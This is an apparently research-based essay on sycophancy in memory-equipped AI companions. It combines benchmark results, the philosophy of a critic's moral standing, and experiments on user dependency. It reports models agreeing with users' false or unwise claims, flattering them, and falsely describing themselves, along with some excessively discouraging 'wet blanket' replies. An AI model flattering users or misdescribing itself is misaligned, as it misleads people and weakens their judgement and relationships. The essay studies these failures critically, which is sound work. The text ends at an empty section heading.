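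Researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using another model to judge its answers. The judge's instructions emphasised either a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. One set of instructions rewarded answers that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement on average than emphasising their opposites. This shows that such training can cause sycophancy, but the researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to cause it. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

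Neither finding explains why a profile or a history would make the problem worse. A model that had learned only to please people would presumably do so with Ruth on the first day too. Memory could add to the problem by giving the model information about what would please her. The experiments on politics and matching profiles support this, since the effects depended on an accurate picture of the user. But this can't be the whole explanation, because another person's friendly conversation also raised agreement, as did the unrelated text that Jain and colleagues used with some models.

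Notes that record opinions as facts could have the same effect, even if the model isn't trying to please anyone. If the companion reads that Ruth's friend is good with money and has no reason to doubt it, it can reasonably go along with the plan, even though the information is bad. This explanation has the most direct experimental support, because when Bensal and colleagues changed the notes, the rate of sycophancy changed too. It explains the ten Reddit stories less easily, because they were new situations that a student would rarely have given an opinion about in earlier chats.

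### Stress tests and ordinary conversations

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a list of about ten memories and then a question that called for an objective answer. The median model failed on 97.8% of the 200 sycophancy questions, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed on 59.0%. Turning memory off reduced the failures substantially.

These figures don't estimate how often a companion would flatter Ruth, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also asked each question three times and counted it as a failure if any answer was bad. Finance questions had the highest failure rate, but there were only four.

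Sycophancy appears to be much less common in ordinary use. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The analysis doesn't separate users with long histories from new ones, so it can't show how much memory contributed. But the rates suggest that the risk is highest on some of the subjects people take to a companion.

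### Newer models

Newer models are often less sycophantic. In one of the two frameworks Mao and colleagues used, GPT-6-Sol's later answers relied on the user's claim in 15.2% of runs, compared with 70.8% for GPT-5.5. The newest models from MiniMax, Z.ai and DeepSeek also generally did better than their predecessors. Anthropic found sycophancy "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 over Sonnet 4.6.

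Saved claims remained a serious handicap for the newest models. In the latest generation of those four families, assistants failed 40.8% of the time when they had saved the claim and 16.8% when they hadn't. That gap of 24.0 percentage points was slightly smaller than their predecessors' 28.6, so although the ratio between the two rates rose from 1.6 to 2.4, memory had not become more dangerous. The new models also saved such claims less often, but most of the progress came from answering better in general.

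Older open models can be very easy to sway. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added one mistaken memory before a factual question. For example, a user might remember learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the answer suggested by the memory 52.3% of the time, up from 24.3% without the memory.

Scores for a model can also go out of date while its name stays the same. The audit *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found less sycophancy in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o in tests through the chat interface. But when it tested one model through the same API two months apart, the model's behaviour completely reversed.

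### Repairs

The simplest repair is to warn the model that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions. When Bensal and colleagues added this warning, Mem0's sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 26.5%. Having the system take notes from the assistant's messages as well as the user's reduced it to 20.3%, and replacing the notes with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation reduced it to 12.8%. The warning lowered the model's score on a separate test of useful recall from 73.6% to 72.6%, while the other two changes raised it slightly.

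Both of the better fixes have weaknesses over eight months. The system that saved the assistant's replies tended to attribute them to the user, so Ruth might appear to believe both that her friend is good with money and that he isn't. The summaries could not reconcile new information with old, and the researchers expect them to get worse as histories grow.

Mao and colleagues tried four repairs on one model, MiniMax-M3. In one framework, having the user take the claim back in conversation cut the failure rate from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the assistant to correct its notes cut the rate to 30.3%, and telling it to treat all notes as unverified cut it to 27.8%. A strong instruction not to save such claims worked about as well as correcting the notes afterwards. So if Ruth changes her mind about her friend, it may be worth asking the companion to change its notes too.

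Filtering memories is riskier. Pulipaka and colleagues let the model see only memories whose wording closely matched the question. With the strictest filter, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%. A companion with that filter might give an independent opinion about the restaurant without knowing that the café had existed.

Ning and colleagues keep the memories but limit what the model may conclude from them. For each memory, their system first generates situations in which it would be useful or misleading. It then writes an instruction on what the memory may support in the present case and checks the answer against that instruction. They report consistent improvements on three benchmarks. This approach suits Ruth's case better than a filter because the companion needs information about both the café and her wish to leave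 her job, and needs to use them for different purposes.

### Staying as frank as on the first day

Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out some fault in 70% of the Reddit stories. With a profile, it did so in about 25%. To make it criticise long-standing users as readily as new ones, its designers would have had to raise that rate by about 45 percentage points. Anyone who saw only the rates before and after this correction would have thought the designers had decided to be harder on established users, although the change would only have restored the model's original readiness to challenge.

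A company could measure the drift by comparing answers with and without memory, and Jain and colleagues suggest that models might do this automatically. In Ruth's case, this comparison would mislead, because removing the memory also removes the facts about the café. With its memory, the companion might object more because it is better informed, even if its threshold for objecting has risen. A fairer check would keep the facts about the café and the savings but remove Ruth's opinions and personality, or present the plan as a stranger's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which models agreed more with beliefs stated in the first person than in the third, so the companion might well answer more frankly if the plan were presented as a stranger's.

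No single correction would suit every companion. An adjustment large enough for GPT-4o Mini would make Claude 4.6 Opus needlessly disagreeable, because a profile barely affected it. There are already signs of this problem. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses (excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones) than its predecessor. The company behind the companion would also have to measure again whenever it changed the model or how it stores memories, even if Ruth's eight months of notes hadn't changed.

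## Standing to criticise, as distinct from being listened to

Suppose a companion has stayed as frank as it was on the first day, and Ruth has come to tolerate it. According to premise 3, whatever makes her tolerate its dissent also makes that dissent legitimate. But credit is a fact about how others will react, while standing is a right, and people can have either without the other.

Desmond is the best-loved member of a bowls club. For ten years he has organised the outings and driven people to hospital. He has also persuaded six of the older members to put their savings into a property fund that doesn't exist. At the annual dinner he criticises the treasurer for being careless with members' money. Everyone murmurs in agreement, and the treasurer apologises. Desmond's credit with the members gets him listened to, but he has no standing to make this criticism because he is defrauding members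 himself. If the fraud came out the next day, he would lose the credit, but he already lacked the standing at the dinner.

A defender of premise 3 could reply that Desmond won his goodwill by fraud, and that honestly earned goodwill does confer standing. But the outings and the lifts to hospital were real. If they would have given an honest man standing but didn't give it to Desmond, then goodwill can't replace honesty here.

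Suppose Ruth steps off the kerb while reading a message, and a stranger shouts that a bus is coming. It would be absurd for her to ask who he is to tell her, even though he has never done anything for her. But if the same stranger then called her an irresponsible wife, she might well ask that.

People can also have standing and be ignored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame describes what the philosopher Vanessa Carbonell calls claimant injustice, in which prejudice stops others from hearing someone's complaint as a moral claim. A new care assistant may have the right to object to how a patient speaks to her, but the ward staff may treat her objection as a fuss about nothing.

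An experiment by Ghezae, Yang and Yu (2025), in *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame*, more formally separated standing from being listened to. Participants read about Amanda, who blames her roommate Becky for downloading music illegally. In most versions Amanda does the same thing herself, and she either admits it or keeps quiet. When she kept quiet, participants thought they would accept the blame more readily in Becky's place than when she admitted it, by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. But keeping quiet didn't significantly change how much standing they thought she had. Her criticism was easier to accept because Becky wouldn't have known that Amanda did it too.

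### What philosophers require of a critic

Much of the modern debate goes back to the political philosopher G. A. Cohen. *Casting the First Stone* (Cohen, 2006) examines replies that deny a critic's right to make a criticism without disputing the criticism itself. One is "look who's talking", as when Shapiro complains that Goldstein missed last night at the club, and Goldstein points out that Shapiro missed two nights last week. Another is "you're involved in it yourself", which covers critics who ordered the act, asked for it, helped with it or supplied the means. Philosophers call the critic's fault hypocrisy in the first case and complicity in the second.

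A third reply is "mind your own business". In *On Minding Your Own Business*, Radzik (2011) objects to a theory on which everyone may sanction every wrongdoer for every wrong. She describes three situations in which only some people may blame the wrongdoer: when someone wrongs only themselves, when the wrong happens inside a special relationship such as a marriage, and when an outsider's blame would interfere with the victim's own vindication. All three could apply to Ruth, because she is risking her own savings and deceiving her husband, and he may want to confront her himself.

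Philosophers disagree about why hypocrisy should matter if the criticism is true. R. Jay Wallace argues that blaming someone commits you to examining yourself. Hypocrites don't do this, so they treat their own interest in escaping blame as more important than everyone else's. Fritz and Miller build on this idea in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018). They define a hypocrite as someone who is blameworthy for breaking a rule and is disposed, without good reason, to blame others but not herself for breaking it. They argue that people have the right to blame each other because they are moral equals, and that a hypocrite forfeits this right by implicitly rejecting that equality.

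Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, treats hypocrisy and complicity as the same fault. He thinks a critic has standing if she is committed to the values that condemn the act, meaning that she endorses them and is at least somewhat motivated to live by them. Her involvement in the act matters only as evidence that she lacks this commitment. Todd imagines a Nazi commander who is secretly sabotaging the regime. To keep up appearances, the commander has to send someone to watch a fence, so he picks the guard he thinks most likely to let prisoners escape, but the guard raises the alarm. Todd thinks the commander can still condemn the guard for obeying the order, even though he gave it.

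Todd leaves the business condition out of his account because it limits only what people may say. Someone can be privately indignant about a neighbour's marriage without having the right to bring it up. An account of Ruth's companion has to include the condition, because the question is whether the companion should speak.

### Bell's objection

The philosopher Macalester Bell rejects all these conditions. Nobody concludes that mean, petty or arrogant critics have lost the right to criticise, and Bell asks why hypocritical ones should be different. Yaure (2025), in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, illustrates her point with an overbearing friend who reproaches him for giving up an exercise regime. The reproach may still be appropriate despite the friend's fault, because it comes from concern for his health. There is also a practical worry that "Who are you to blame me?" is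 a convenient reply for people who have no answer to the criticism.

Fritz and Miller agree that petty and arrogant blame is also morally objectionable, but they reply that hypocrisy is different because it rejects the equality that gives people the right to blame. They also concede that blame from someone without standing could still be appropriate on balance. Their claim that hypocrites forfeit the right to blame is doubtful. A burglar shows no respect for other people's right to their homes, but he keeps the right to his own. Some rights can be forfeited this way, since an attacker can hardly complain when his victim hits back, but Fritz and Miller would have to show that the right to blame is one of them.

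Ori Herstein offers a more modest defence. When someone blames you, their telling you to stop or apologise gives you a reason to do so, on top of the reasons you already had. If they lack standing, you may ignore the instruction without considering its merits, but the original reasons remain. On this view, Ruth could dismiss a hypocrite's scolding about her husband, but she would still have to consider the fact that half the money is his.

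Yaure offers a different compromise. He thinks people ask about a critic's standing because it is easier to judge than whether the criticism is accurate and proportionate. Outsiders often don't know the facts, and hypocrites and accomplices have reasons to distort them. But he finds it unclear what is left to object to if we assume that a hypocrite's criticism is true and no harsher than it should be.

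If Yaure is right, Ruth should spend less time asking whether a companion has standing and more time checking the agreement. That seems correct when the dispute is about money, but it is less convincing in Desmond's case. Even if the treasurer was careless and Desmond's reproach was exactly as severe as it should have been, many people would still feel that he, of all people, should have left it to someone else.

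Ghezae and colleagues' research raises a different problem for the idea that standing is earned. In one of their studies, Mark admits that he sometimes hits his dog, and his coworker James blames him for it. When James hit his own dog too, participants rated his standing about 44 points lower than when he had no dog. When he had a dog and never hit it, they rated his standing about 6 points higher than when he had none, a difference that could be chance. Participants seemed to assume that anyone may object to an obvious wrong until they show bad faith. The stories were about people blaming people, so people might not extend the same presumption to software. If they did, Ruth's companion would have had standing to object to an obvious wrong on the first day, and could only have kept or lost it over the eight months.

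### Can a companion be a hypocrite?

Philosophers have written far more about whether people can blame an AI than about whether an AI may blame people. The first debate matters for the second because, on Fritz and Miller's account, a hypocrite has to be blameworthy. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that AI systems can be blameworthy, since their behaviour can show the quality of their will. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr argues that an AI is a tool built by people with interests of their own, and that treating it as a moral agent helps those people dodge responsibility.

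If Wasserziehr is right, a companion can't be a hypocrite, but this doesn't give it standing to blame its user, because something that can't be blameworthy probably can't blame anyone either. Fritz and Miller define blame as a belief that someone did wrong together with an attitude such as resentment or indignation, and a tool has no such attitude. It might still produce a sentence telling Ruth that she is treating her husband badly. That sentence would be a criticism, possibly a true one, but it wouldn't express anyone's blame unless it expressed the company's.

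Models can at least behave much like hypocrites. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), models that had just done well on a probability task rated an imaginary Person X, who had used the same kind of reasoning to judge that a man was more likely to be a doctor. GPT-4o gave Person X a median of 2 for being fair, just, accurate and intelligent, well below neutral. Human participants were also hypocritical, but milder, with medians of 3 to 4. These results show inconsistency, but Fritz and Miller's hypocrite also spares herself the blame she directs at others. Testing for that would require the model to rate the same judgement once as its own and once as Person X's.

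Ruth can notice a double standard without a theory of machine agency. If her companion falsely told her on Monday that it had been thinking about her all weekend, she could fairly object when it told her on Tuesday that she should be honest with her husband. Lita, the companion that described itself as growing while most of its memory had failed, would have been badly placed to lecture anyone about candour. On Todd's account, Ruth's objection would be that nothing in the companion's behaviour shows a commitment to honesty. The companion could then fix this by no longer saying such things, and that would work as well in week one as in month eight.

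A deeper objection is that software can't make moral demands at all. *AI and the second person standpoint* applies Stephen Darwall's view that moral demands depend on people recognising each other's authority to make them. Monti argues in the journal *Philosophy of AI* that because chatbots aren't communicative agents, their influence on people's decisions isn't reciprocal. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025) goes further, arguing that interacting with current chatbots often offends human dignity.

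Even if all of this is true, Ruth's companion could still tell her that her husband would be entitled to be angry. It would be describing a demand he could make rather than making one of its own. In Herstein's terms, it would give her the reasons without the instruction. This covers most of what a decent friend would say about the husband, and the companion doesn't have to be a person to say it.

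### Is it complicit?

Suppose Ruth first mentioned the restaurant in March. The companion called it a wonderful idea, helped her think of names and drew up an optimistic budget. In August it tells her she is being reckless with her savings. Ruth can reasonably answer that it has been encouraging her for five months.

Matt King, a philosopher who has written sceptically about standing, gives a similar example. Charlie knows that Linus is trying to give up sweets and takes him to dinner next door to a superb ice-cream shop. Linus gives in, and Charlie scolds him. King thinks Charlie has done nothing wrong, or at worst been a little unkind, but is still in a poor position to complain. Todd replies that if Charlie seems out of order, it is because choosing that restaurant suggests he never cared much about Linus's diet.

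In Ruth's case, the difference depends on why the companion encouraged her. If it didn't yet know that she would be putting in everything she had, Todd would let it object once it found out, though King might still find its objection awkward. If it praised the plan because it tends to agree with whatever she wants, it has little right to reproach her on either view. This second case is a realistic possibility. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) cites evidence that models gloss over wrongdoing where human commenters point it out, and most models become more agreeable when they have information about the user.

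This is a serious problem for premise 3. Five months of enthusiasm may well have raised the companion's credit by making Ruth fonder of it and readier to hear it out, but they also made it complicit, which weakens its standing to criticise her. Credit and standing can therefore change in opposite directions over time.

It is less clear how much of an accomplice the companion is. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a person who set an innocuous goal and an AI that used illegal means to reach it. They held the AI more responsible than the person, and their judgements of what had caused the harm changed with how much agency each had. So people will assign some blame to software. But Ruth makes the decision and her companion has only encouraged her, so its share would probably be much smaller.

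A person in that position would own up. Todd discusses Paul, who left his wife and baby at 25 to travel the world and at 45 is a devoted husband and father. Todd thinks Paul may blame a young man for doing the same, provided Paul doesn't pretend to be shocked. Owning up also helps a little with observers. When Amanda admitted her own downloads, feeling guilty about them raised her standing by about 7 points compared with feeling no guilt, but she still fell well short of an Amanda who had never done it.

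A companion may not even be able to apologise. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot Apologies*, doubt that chatbots are the kind of agents that can. According to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, conversation creates commitments, and it is hard to say who bears them when one speaker is a chatbot. Either the chatbot isn't really speaking, or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

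A retraction can be useful without being an apology, though. If the companion tells Ruth that it praised the plan in March without asking what she would live on, she learns that its praise was poor evidence, and she can use that whether or not the companion felt sorry. Although contributing to a mistake weakens the right to reproach someone for it, it strengthens the case for correcting the facts. Someone who gave a walker the wrong directions has good reason to go after him and correct them, even if they are in no position to call him a fool for getting lost.

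### Does the company's interest spoil the criticism?

Some philosophers think a bad motive can remove standing. A reply to Cohen, also called *Casting the first stone*, argues that Cohen had no standing to make the condemnation in his paper, because it was ungrounded and came from anger. A company that profits when people spend more time with its product also has a motive, though it is financial rather than angry.

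If Ruth starts going out with colleagues on Thursdays, her companion might suggest that she is neglecting herself by staying out so late. The company that runs it gains if she stays in and chats. The remark might still be correct, just as a surgeon who is paid per operation may be right that a patient needs one. But both Ruth and the patient would be wise to get a second opinion.

If the company's interest in revenue affects what the companion writes, it does so through choices about training and design, perhaps without anybody having intended that result. Ruth can't inspect those choices, so the company's interest is mainly a reason for distrust, as it would be if the companion warned her against cancelling her subscription. The companion's standing would be threatened more directly if the company had designed it to express concern in order to keep her talking, because the criticism would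 then be a way of using her trust.

### Is Ruth's life its business?

Ruth has told the companion about her marriage, her money and her health, but that does not necessarily make them its business. A woman who has complained to her hairdresser about her husband every six weeks for a decade would still be startled if the hairdresser told her that she was the one at fault.

Philosophers have several theories of what makes a wrong someone's business. On some theories, the wrong must fall within a community that the critic shares with the wrongdoer. On others, it must damage a relationship between them. Ruth's lie to her husband does not obviously meet either condition for her companion. Severity also matters. Radzik observes that neighbours hesitate to interfere with how a parent treats a child until the treatment gets bad enough. Similarly, if Ruth were planning to leave her husband without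 money for his medicine, few people would object that it was none of her companion's business.

The philosopher Justin Snedegar argues that two people may negotiate what counts as meddling between them. This suits a companion, because Ruth can tell it what counts. She can make her finances its business by asking for its honest opinion of them, and she can put them off limits again later.

The message about the fixed-term deposit is different because she is asking the companion to write the lie, and it doesn't need an interest in her marriage to have a say in that.

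### Four sources of standing

If goodwill doesn't give a companion standing to criticise Ruth, that standing might come from their shared history, something like a professional role, her invitation, or her interests. How well each works depends on the criticism.

| | Correcting a fact about shareholders | Questioning the plan | Criticising how she treats her husband | Declining to write the false message |
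|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared history | Not needed | Supplies knowledge, but not permission | Weak, and weaker if it encouraged her | Not needed |
| Professional role | Enough | Enough, within the role's subject | Seldom enough | Enough, and sometimes a duty |
| Ruth's invitation | Not needed | Enough until she withdraws it | Enough if she invited that kind of criticism | Not needed |
| Ruth's interests | Enough | Enough if the loss would be serious | Weak, since the interests at stake are mostly his | Weak, for the same reason |

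Correcting a fact needs hardly any standing. The companion isn't demanding anything, and Ruth can check the agreement herself. If Desmond told her that lenders are paid before shareholders, it would be just as true. The stranger at the kerb likewise needed hardly any standing to shout about the bus.

Declining to help needs little standing either, because the companion is deciding only what it will write. An accountant can refuse to sign false accounts even for a new client. But if the companion then adds three paragraphs about trust in marriage, it is criticising her conduct, and the refusal doesn't give it the right to do that.

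A role helps most in justifying questions about the plan. A financial adviser may ask on the first day what Ruth will live on if the opening is delayed, and would be negligent not to. That permission doesn't extend to her marriage. A companion has at best part of such a role, since no professional body licensed it and Ruth may have signed up for company rather than advice. Her interests can partly make up for this, because losing all her savings would be serious enough for almost anyone to mention. But her interests can't justify every remark, or the companion could also bring up her posture, how much coffee she drinks and when she goes to bed.

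Moral criticism is the hardest to justify. Ruth's interests don't support it well, since she may be better off if her husband never finds out. His interests support it, but they don't make the companion the right one to speak for him. Her invitation is the best available source of standing. If she once asked the companion to tell her when she was behaving badly, she can't easily accuse it of meddling when it does. But a known liar who judges your honesty is still a hypocrite, even if you invited the judgment.

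Among friends, shared history seems to justify moral criticism. Part of the reason may be that each friend knows the other's life and can criticise it in return. The friend who tells Ruth she is wronging her husband has let Ruth see her own marriage over the years, and knows that Ruth may bring it up. Ruth's AI companion has no marriage, and nothing Ruth could say about its conduct would affect it the way her friend's criticism affects her.

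These sources might not combine into a single overall standing. In *Blame's Topography*, Reis-Dennis argues that philosophers are wrong to theorise about blame in general, because it includes different emotions, each with its own logic. A friend who is hurt that Ruth lied and a stranger who is indignant about it don't need the same credentials. If that is true of blame alone, there is even less reason to expect one standard to cover blame, financial questions and a correction about shareholders.

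Standing also doesn't entitle a critic to be as harsh as she likes. In *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, Wen and Williams (2022) consider robots that call out people's bad behaviour. They argue that a response whose harshness doesn't match the offence can make communication less effective and damage the person's rapport with the robot. Their simple mathematical model weighs the good a rebuke might do against the embarrassment it causes, and they use it largely to show how much such a model leaves out.

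### What the eight months add

Time is valuable to a companion because it can learn what Ruth herself believes. Suppose that in the third month she was furious with her brother for hiding a loan from his wife, and called it unforgivable. When she asks for the message about the fixed-term deposit, the companion can remind her of that and ask whether this is different. It doesn't need any moral authority of its own to do so, because the standard is hers. She may have a good answer or have changed her mind about her brother, or the note may have exaggerated what she said, so the companion should ask rather than accuse her of inconsistency.

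Knowing Ruth better can also give the companion a reason to say less. The philosopher Angela Smith points out that when people already reproach themselves for a wrong and are trying to change, others may have no grounds for criticising them further. If Ruth has spent three evenings telling the companion how ashamed she is of deceiving her husband, the companion would add nothing by telling her that it was wrong. A stranger who knew about the money but not about those evenings might press the point.

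An invitation to criticise can last. If Ruth said in January that she wanted to hear about it whenever she was being stupid with money, the companion still has her permission in August. It should be careful about inferring permission from her tolerance. If she has put up with blunt comments on her job application for months, that shows only that she accepts blunt comments on job applications.

Todd distinguishes the moral standing to blame from social standing as a reliable judge, which takes longer to recover. He compares this to a film critic who has praised a terrible film. She can admit the mistake at once, but readers will want to see some better reviews before they trust her again. A companion could build a track record if it had warned Ruth about several things and turned out to be right. Eight months of agreeing with her wouldn't count, because the companion made no judgments that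 could have proved wrong. And if the company replaces the model, any earlier record was earned by a different model under the same name.

Suppose finally that Ruth exports her companion's notes and gives them to a new companion. On its first day it knows about the café, the brother's loan and the invitation she gave in January, though it might need to ask whether the invitation still holds. It can correct the same facts and ask her the same questions as the old one. It has no goodwill from the bad evenings, so she may be slower to listen. But it never called the restaurant a wonderful idea, so it is better placed than the old companion to tell her that she is being reckless.

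## Dependency: what agreement and challenge do to users over time

The old companion may be in a poor position to call Ruth reckless, but she still talks to it every night. If months of agreement make her worse at judging a plan, or less inclined to ask a friend about it, the case for challenging her gets stronger with time, whatever credit or standing the companion has. But being challenged could also make her rely on the companion even more, which would weaken that case.

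### Attachment without dependency

A user is dependent on a companion when relying on it displaces their own judgement or other relationships, or when they find it hard to stop. Most reliance isn't dependency in this sense. Ruth can rely on her companion to word her letters, as she relies on a calculator for her tax, without losing much. Walter depends heavily on Joan for lifts in Emerson's sense, but relying on her for them doesn't displace his own judgement or his other relationships.

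People can feel attached to a companion without depending on it. Ruth could be very fond of hers, miss it on holiday and still ring her sister first when something goes wrong. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, describe a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues that measured both attachment and dependency. Participants encouraged to talk to a chatbot about personal matters for ten minutes a day became more attached to it, but not more dependent on it.

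It is hard to say when reliance on a companion becomes excessive. When someone uses AI to make a decision, researchers can call it overreliance if the person accepts a wrong answer, but they can't apply that test to comfort. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, therefore look for reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to someone's autonomy, rather than simply heavy. They read 114 conversations donated by 110 Character.ai and Replika users and marked 14 kinds of behaviour that might be signs of overreliance.

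At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but the most common signs were fairly mild. The most widespread was treating the AI as a real companion, for instance by asking about its life as a spy, and the most frequent was talking about one's private life. Only 13 conversations showed someone letting the AI settle an emotional question, such as whether they were overthinking a relationship, and only five contained a remark about not needing to talk to other people. The researchers could link harm to the AI in 10.5% of the conversations.

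Just five conversations contained 60.7% of all the messages that showed any of these signs. A transcript can't show whether someone has stopped ringing their sister, and half of the chat histories with usable dates covered no more than a few hours, so these figures describe what companion users say more than what months of use do to them.

### What agreement does to a quarrel

There is better evidence that agreement affects people's judgement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined having done something that Reddit users had judged to be wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed it or disapproved. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their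 own with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved.

People the AI had backed felt more in the right than those it had contradicted, by 62% and 43% in the imagined cases and 25% in the real quarrels. They were also less willing to apologise, make the first move or change their behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the imagined cases and 10% in the real quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those the AI had backed apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those it had contradicted.

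The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the replies almost certainly caused these differences. It is less clear whether agreement made people more stubborn, disapproval made them more conciliatory, or both, because there was no neutral version for comparison. The researchers left it out because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. If disapproval contributed much to the difference, even a companion that has no history with a user can get them to reconsider a quarrel.

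Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral AI in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. In their study of 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more than those who talked to a neutral AI, or consider that person's point of view less. The two results don't conflict outright, because blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise, but they suggest that disapproval accounted for a good part of what Cheng and colleagues found.

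All of this concerns what people intended after a single conversation. Nobody checked whether they went on to apologise.

### Three weeks of advice

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to Ruth's situation. They recruited a sample of 1,400 American adults that matched the census for age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed the results of 1,364. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI.

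People in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks, each on a personal topic they picked from a list of 16. The researchers wrote the list around possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreement might do harm. The group with no AI only filled in surveys at the beginning and end.

All three AIs were the same version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic one had instructions to agree with the user and support their views. For the neutral one, a second run of the model removed any approving language from each answer. The challenging one had the neutral AI's instructions plus a hidden exchange in which a user asked the model to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning.

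That is a crude kind of challenge. The instruction applied however weak the grounds for an objection were, so the AI would look for flaws in good plans as well as bad ones. The experiment therefore tests a habit of objecting rather than the well-chosen objection Ruth might need.

The table compares the sycophantic AI with the neutral one. The top four rows are the primary outcomes, which the researchers chose in advance. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the spread of scores between people.

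| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral | *d* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for asking close friends and family, rather than the AI, for advice | Smaller, by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale | 0.19 | 0.034 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | −0.08 | 0.295 |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 | 0.861 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference | 0.06 | 0.263 |
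| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Lower (5.51 against 5.70) | 0.20 | 0.022 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | −0.03 | 0.719 |

Only one of the four primary outcomes changed, and the effect was small (0.19). A randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be more drawn to the AI than a randomly chosen person from the neutral group about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The difference appeared early and then persisted, so it is not evidence that people grow steadily more drawn to an agreeable companion over eight months.

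The result for social satisfaction is in some ways more worrying, although the measure was exploratory. People with the sycophantic AI saw as much of others as before but enjoyed it slightly less. Ibrahim and colleagues think this is because the AI set a standard that friends couldn't meet. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by their AI, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The explanation fits the statistics, but the researchers didn't randomise how well understood people felt, so something else could have caused both changes.

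A shorter experiment with 592 people suggests how an agreeable companion might distance Ruth from her friends. After a single conversation about a personal problem, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the problem (*d* = 0.18). They were also more inclined to feel that they had talked about it enough (*d* = 0.26). If Ruth's companion tells her that the restaurant is a wonderful idea, she may not mention it to her sister, who might have asked about the lease.

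These comparisons measure the harm of agreeing relative to staying neutral, so they can't show whether challenge helps. Ibrahim and colleagues don't report that the challenging AI protected people's friendships any better than the neutral one. People felt better right after talking to the sycophantic AI than after talking to either of the others, but its effect on their emotional well-being didn't differ from the others'.

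### Whether people got used to being challenged

People showed little sign of warming to the challenging AI over the 12 conversations, as we would expect them to if familiarity earned an AI some room to disagree. Participants rated the AI after each conversation, and the sycophantic one scored higher than the other two on how well it understood them, how helpful it was, how they felt afterwards and whether they meant to follow its advice.

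Only ratings of feeling understood rose over the three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues report a small increase for the sycophantic AI, a smaller one for the neutral AI, and none for the challenging AI. Other ratings, such as mood and certainty, stayed level or fell slightly.

Across the three AI groups, 15.7% of participants failed to complete all 12 conversations, and the rate for the challenging AI didn't differ significantly from the others. In the group with no AI, 10% missed the final survey. But the researchers paid participants and gave them a bonus for finishing, so these results don't show that paying customers would have stayed with the challenging AI.

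The software also deleted each conversation when it ended, so in the twelfth conversation the challenging AI had no more information about a user than in the first, and it couldn't refer to anything it had helped with. It had also been critical from the start, so nobody experienced what Ruth would if an agreeable companion became franker in month eight. The result suggests that a critic earns little goodwill from 12 conversations alone, but leaves open what shared history might add.

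### Why companies have little reason to challenge

The same experiments show why a company might prefer its companion to agree. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' studies rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than the disapproving ones. They were also 13% more willing to return to an agreeable AI with similar questions, and trusted its competence and honesty more.

Many people choose agreement even after trying the alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to the sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs without telling them which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that its advice was the most useful.

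If the company behind Ruth's companion makes it franker about money and she uses it less because she is annoyed, the company will see the drop in next week's figures. If the companion stays agreeable and the restaurant fails a year later, the company's figures won't show her lost savings, and she may well blame the friend, the landlord or the weather rather than the companion.

In principle, a company could sell frankness to people who want it. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice, so there is some demand. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' studies often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest" too, so someone looking for an honest companion could easily buy a flattering one and be satisfied with it.

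Some users notice when an AI agrees with everything they say. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who complained that ChatGPT's feedback had become meaningless because it would support any position they took. A company that loses users like these has a reason to make its companion more frank, though its reason to keep everyone else happy is probably stronger.

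### Longer use, and people who chose it

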